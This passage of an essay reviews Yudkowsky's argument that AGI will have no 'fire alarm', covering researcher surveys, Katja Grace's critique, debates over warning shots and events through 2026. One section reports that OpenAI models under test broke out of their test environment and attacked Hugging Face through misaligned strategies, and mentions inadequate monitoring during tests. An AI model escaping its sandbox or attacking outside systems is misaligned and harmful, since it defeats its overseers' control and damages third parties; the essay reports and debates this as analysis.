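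His other evidence comes from a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Some gave a 50% chance that within 44 years machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their answer was 121 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should be close together. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the researchers were producing numbers for something they could not estimate.

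In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the survey with two later rounds and found that the gap persisted. The newest round, from October 2023, had 2,778 respondents.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

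Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the two questions differed in more than whether they asked about tasks or occupations. People asked about occupations had first given dates for four particular jobs and for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have led them to give a later final answer. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

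A different comparison in the 2023 survey supports Yudkowsky better, because all respondents were asked about the same event. When asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks, they gave a combined answer of 17 years away. When asked for probabilities for particular years, they gave a combined answer of 34 years away. A forecast that doubles depending on the form of the question can't reflect a very firm view. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a single year, and combines the answers to both questions into a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

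A more recent panel gave similarly wide ranges. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The panel's definition covered only non-physical work, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the earlier surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so there is no way to check which experts to trust.

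Forecasters have a better record over shorter periods than the silence at the conference would suggest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median one-year forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.

Over eighteen months, however, AI progressed faster than AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had expected, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In the 2026 panel, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new model reached 3.1 before the survey closed three weeks later. If Yudkowsky thought short-term forecasting was hopeless, he was too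 pessimistic, but most of the errors have been underestimates of progress, as he warned.

### Disputed milestones

Yudkowsky also thinks people will be able to explain away any impressive AI achievement instead of taking it as a sign that AGI is near. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. A success is therefore evidence about both how capable AI has become and how easy the task was.

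When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine could play superb chess with techniques that did not generalise. But Yudkowsky thought the methods behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, looked fairly general, and he took its success as a sign that existing techniques would go further than he had expected. Anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy. He says one would need to watch a thousand Earths and count how often AGI followed within ten years of a computer winning at Go to settle the question.

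He adds that leading researchers had already said they would believe AGI was imminent once they could see how to build it with current tools, once their work stopped feeling difficult, or once an AI impressed them with human-like intelligence that did not seem like mere engineering. He argues that these things would happen only when AGI was practically finished or already running.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a clearer sign would produce a competent response. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution foolish enough to make a gross mistake will not act wisely after the next disaster. In his example, a country that protects everyone's bank account with a nine-digit number stored as plain text will not fix the problem properly after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, because a country capable of a proper fix would never have set up such a system. Similarly, he saw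 that MIRI supporters who planned to donate "next year" often still had the same plan a year later.

This is a separate claim from the absence of an alarm. Governments could respond badly even after an alarm, or respond well to evidence that many people disputed. Yudkowsky supports the law with illustrations rather than a study of how institutions behave after disasters, so it is better read as a reason for low expectations than as a rule. He acknowledges that incentives can reduce people's biases somewhat and that some donors did begin giving later.

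### The predictions

Yudkowsky's central prediction is that, until an AGI is running, there will be "no unmistakable sign" that everyone knows and agrees on and that lets people act without worrying that it is too early. He specifically rules out an undisputed, socially accepted sign ten, five or two years beforehand. He also predicts that any general panic about AI would match the real timeline only by coincidence and would focus on relatively trivial dangers.

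Yudkowsky accepts that there may be signs of approaching AGI, and that near the end they may become so blatant that it becomes respectable to say AGI is ten or fifteen years away. Even then, he expects some researchers to say that they don't know how to build AGI, and heads of major laboratories to keep dismissing fears of extinction as a distraction from respectable concerns such as biased loan decisions. He describes a possible flood of alarming research papers, but calls that scenario implausibly specific and thinks there is a substantial probability that few signs will be visible outside a secret project.

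Yudkowsky gives no date for AGI and says nobody else can reliably predict one either. He also doesn't predict that nobody will prepare, since the essay urges its readers to do so. He says flatly that there will be no fire alarm, but later concedes that some future event might change the situation in a way he can't foresee.

Agreement by everyone is a very demanding standard that even real fire alarms don't meet. A few prominent dissenters would make Yudkowsky's prediction literally true, even if most governments and researchers regarded action on AGI as respectable. The prediction is much more informative about how people will behave if "everyone" means enough people that an ordinary person can act without risking embarrassment. His own account of what an alarm is for supports that reading.

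## Replies to the argument and the record of events, 2021 to 2026

### Grace's critique

The fullest reply to Yudkowsky's essay is *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). Katja Grace, who also helps run the surveys that ask AI researchers when AGI will arrive, agrees with about half of what he wrote. She tentatively accepts what she calls the fear shame hypothesis, that people take too few precautions because they expect others to think less of them for being afraid. But she doubts that fire alarms work mainly by creating common knowledge, so she also doubts that it matters much whether AGI has a fire alarm.

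People often stay where they are when an alarm sounds. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added a smoke alarm, and the participant, sitting among actors, still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and readily left when a person in a vest told them to. Both films are demonstrations rather than measurements, but Kinateder and Warren found much the same in their laboratory.

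Grace also asks what becomes common knowledge when an alarm rings. It can't be that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. It could be that there is some small chance of fire, but hardly anyone knows what chance an alarm implies. It could also be that leaving is no longer embarrassing, but that isn't common knowledge in the strict sense, because people know that others sometimes ignore alarms and so can't be sure that everyone else will approve of leaving.

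This last argument proves less than it seems to, since people rarely need certainty about what others think. Take the earlier example, in which smoke meant an expected loss of 50 from staying, leaving cost 1 and embarrassment cost 100. Suppose now that there is only a probability *q* that the others will think someone foolish for leaving. He leaves when

*pL* > *c* + *qe*,

which here means when *q* is below 49%. An alarm that merely made disapproval unlikely would be enough. This rescues a weaker version of Yudkowsky's mechanism, but it also supports Grace's main point. Anything that lowers *q* helps a little, and no single event has to lower it for everybody at once.

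Grace thinks alarms work in several ways. An alarm gives a nervous person impersonal evidence to point to, so he doesn't have to defend his own sense of smell. In a school or dormitory, it means that someone in authority wants the building empty and that anyone who stays risks getting in trouble. People can also promise in advance to leave if the alarm rings, when promising doesn't make them look scared. The noise is also unpleasant enough to drive people out. She guesses that alarms mostly help by alerting people who have no other sign of fire, such as those who are asleep, although she recalls data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake.

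She argues that without an alarm, groups usually respond to danger gradually. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, someone agrees, another person goes to look, and the group grows more or less worried depending on what they find. Each person who shows concern makes it less embarrassing for the next to do the same.

Grace sees the same pattern in public life. Small groups worried about CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in a 1976 report and several countries banned some uses. Concern about recombinant DNA, made by splicing together genetic material from different organisms, began with a few people and met opposition from other scientists throughout. Grace can't identify any single event that made climate change a standard concern on the political left. Her accounts are brief, and she chose risks that people did take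 seriously, so the examples show that gradual escalation can work but not how often it does.

She also questions whether the groups in the smoke experiment made a mistake. The smoke was harmless, so the students who stayed were right. Three people who all doubt that smoke is dangerous have more evidence than one person does, and perhaps people on their own overreact. But the students could not know that the smoke was harmless, and reporting it would have taken very little effort. The group's calm is also poor evidence of safety if each person is calm only because the others are.

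Grace comes to doubt that fear of looking frightened is the right description. The students in the seizure study held back even though nobody could see them. She feels a similar reluctance about wearing a cape in public or leaving a big party without saying goodbye, and neither involves danger.

A commenter on her essay replied that she had shown only that alarms do not arise by themselves. On this view, the lack of an alarm is still bad news, because societies coordinate poorly before a disaster when nothing creates common knowledge, as the response to COVID-19 showed. COVID-19 is an awkward example, though, because the World Health Organization did raise an alarm, declaring an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and many governments still did little until March. The delay is a reason not to rely on gradual escalation when cases double every few days, and it suggests that a public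 announcement does not make people act unless somebody has the authority to enforce it.

### Warning shots

People who accept that AGI has no fire alarm may still hope that a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident, would persuade governments to act. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which concerns how capable AI has become and typically involves no damage, from a warning shot, which involves an AI making dangerous decisions.

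Nate Soares of MIRI argued against that hope in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). In early 2021, he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. A pandemic had just killed millions, and he reasoned that if campaigners could not now get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, they would never get them to restrain AI. In his view, only a handful of researchers wanted the virus work to continue, whereas enormous commercial interests favour AI. By late 2022, he wrote, the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

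Readers objected that Soares was generalising from one failure. They noted that governments had acted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, repaired their computers before the year 2000, helped secure Soviet nuclear weapons and set up a system to track asteroids. A reader in Britain had found pandemic policy easy to influence. A defender replied that AGI is harder than any of these problems, so campaigners would need a government to perform better than any government ever has.

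The millennium bug appears on both sides of this argument. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists it among predicted catastrophes that never happened, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's remark in the book that history is full of catastrophic risks "being minimised and ignored". But when people fix a problem in time, the warning can look false afterwards, so it is hard to tell from a list of past warnings whether societies worry too much or too little.

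*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that people learn most from an event when they have prepared for it. ChatGPT changed the post author's outlook at once, but only because the author had spent years working out what such a system would mean. In a passage quoted in a comment on the post, the essayist Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". When an incident occurs, nothing terrible has happened yet, so somebody can always call it a minor bug. Yudkowsky had made the same point about impressive achievements.

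*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful. Early writers on AI safety, including Yudkowsky, often assumed that AI would go from seeming fine to being unstoppable too quickly for a survivable accident to happen first. That looks less likely now that AI systems have improved unevenly and over several years in public view. The objection only partly applies to the 2017 essay, which allowed for some visible signs.

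The claim met a test case in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to exploit vulnerable software broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate damage was limited and that many people called the incident a warning shot. The headline of Muncaster's (2026) article in Infosecurity Magazine attributed the phrase to OpenAI as well. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI blames the intrusion on models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and calls it the most severe activity of this kind it has identified from its models.

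Others disagreed that it was a warning. Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which had followed a logical path to an outside server. In his view, alarmed observers had uncritically accepted the industry's own story about how powerful its products are. Although a company had actually been attacked, this response is very close to the one Gwern had predicted.

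### Voicing the worry

Whether events since 2022 confirm Yudkowsky's prediction depends on what a fire alarm for AGI would have to do. It could make it socially acceptable to worry about AGI, settle how near AGI is, or settle what to do about it.

Yudkowsky's essay has held up least well on whether fears of extinction from AI would become respectable. He had expected the heads of major laboratories to go on dismissing such fears as a distraction. In late 2022, a reader of Soares's post cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Six months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025)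 points out that the signatories also included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the original book was an instant bestseller, that Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon both praised it, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows the post with 169 million views a week later. Coleman (2026) says in *5 ALARM FIRE ALERT* that 68% of American voters support pausing the most advanced AI and banning superintelligence, but the campaigning newsletter names no pollster, so the figure deserves little weight.

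The best evidence on Yudkowsky's side is that people still ridicule warnings about AI. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) used Coxon's resignation in a comic tournament of doomsday scenarios. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes how an audience at a book talk laughed when he asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres seem so disconnected. Wennerberg also complains that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris buried a startling estimate, a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will upend ordinary life within a year, in a long and heavily qualified post. Yudkowsky still thinks embarrassment matters. "Humans have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist," he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*.

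Even so, a person who worries about extinction can now quote the leaders of the companies building the technology. Unless "everyone" is taken literally, this part of the prediction has failed. It failed gradually, as Grace expected, and partly through public statements by eminent people, the kind of event she thought most useful. She had suggested that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo's success was, because an eminent person takes responsibility for the judgment. But the companies whose leaders voiced this worry by signing the 2023 statement still went on training more capable models.

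### How near AGI is

Reaching milestones has done little to settle the debate over AGI. By 2019, language models were getting more than 90% of Winograd schemas right, a feat that one of Yudkowsky's conference panellists had named. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which some people had proposed as an alarm. A month later, Fortune (2025) described a shift away from the industry's earlier excitement about AGI.

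Forecasts remain far apart. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to match the researchers at an AI company would arrive in 2027 on the current path. Three days later, *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gave a possible median of early 2028 for superintelligence. That spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had forecast AGI for 2050. The panel answered before some of the evidence behind the November forecasts came out, and the definitions differ, but these differences would not explain a gap of more than twenty years between people who agreed about the state of the field.

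Yudkowsky predicted this disagreement. The argument against him is that an undisputed sign was never necessary. Anyone who wants to prepare for AGI within two years can now cite published forecasts and detailed arguments, and if the shortest forecasts prove right, the world will have had warning. However, he allowed that signs might become blatant near the end, so early dates from a few forecasters don't contradict him.

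Some people think AGI is already here, which makes the prediction harder to judge. Fortune quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AGI had been "achieved internally", and by January 2026 some writers were saying that it had plainly arrived and that nobody would ever know exactly when. If they are right, Yudkowsky's prediction has come true, because AGI came without a sign that everyone accepted. But the catastrophe he feared did not come with it, so missing the moment did little harm. Otherwise, the prediction is still open. In either case, an alarm tied to the word "AGI" would be of little use, because people would argue about whether it should have rung.

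### What to do about it

The essay's advice on what to do holds up well. The Hugging Face attack started an argument about a different policy. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, safety advocates worried that open-weights models, which anyone can download, would soon be able to carry out similar attacks. Many companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to ban such models, and dozens formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyberdefence.

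People inside the companies also disagreed. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and again demanded a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek. Intellectuals were still arguing about whether there was an emergency. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called the psychologist Steven Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) returned to the difference between "AI safety and AI doom".

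Jurkovic's advice fits Soares's pessimism about warning shots. Jurkovic thinks a pause may be necessary within a year, but he recommends lobbying Congress or the president for one only if there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

It may be unfair to expect an alarm to make people agree on what to do. Grace points out that when everyone agrees it is time to act, some will want to take a look and others to jump out of the window. People don't have that argument when a building's fire alarm sounds because someone has already chosen the exit route.

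Embarrassment also explains little of the failure to act before the attack. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. By this account, the employees did speak up, and the company put its release schedule ahead of their warning.

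### Alarms agreed in advance

Grace's most practical point is that people build fire alarms. *Security mindset, fire alarms and trigger signatures* likewise raises the question of what useful alarms people could build with present knowledge, even if AGI has no natural one. Grace recommends choosing measurable benchmarks before social pressure sets in, and getting respected authorities to agree on what the benchmarks mean and what precautions should follow. People can write a cautious rule for a distant emergency, and obey it later, without looking frightened.

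OpenAI proposed something similar in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction.

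Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks. That can make a model more capable without improving its prediction of text, so the alarm could fail to go off as the danger grew.

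The proposal has some of what Grace asks for. The measure is impersonal, and companies would commit before reaching the limit. It could also create the common knowledge Yudkowsky thought was missing, since each company would know that its rivals had accepted the same limit and could worry less about falling behind if it stopped. But people could still argue over what counts as "adequate safeguards", the kind of argument an alarm is supposed to prevent, and nobody outside the companies would have the power to make them stop.

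A law could supply that power. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it. By 4 December, OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on what to measure.
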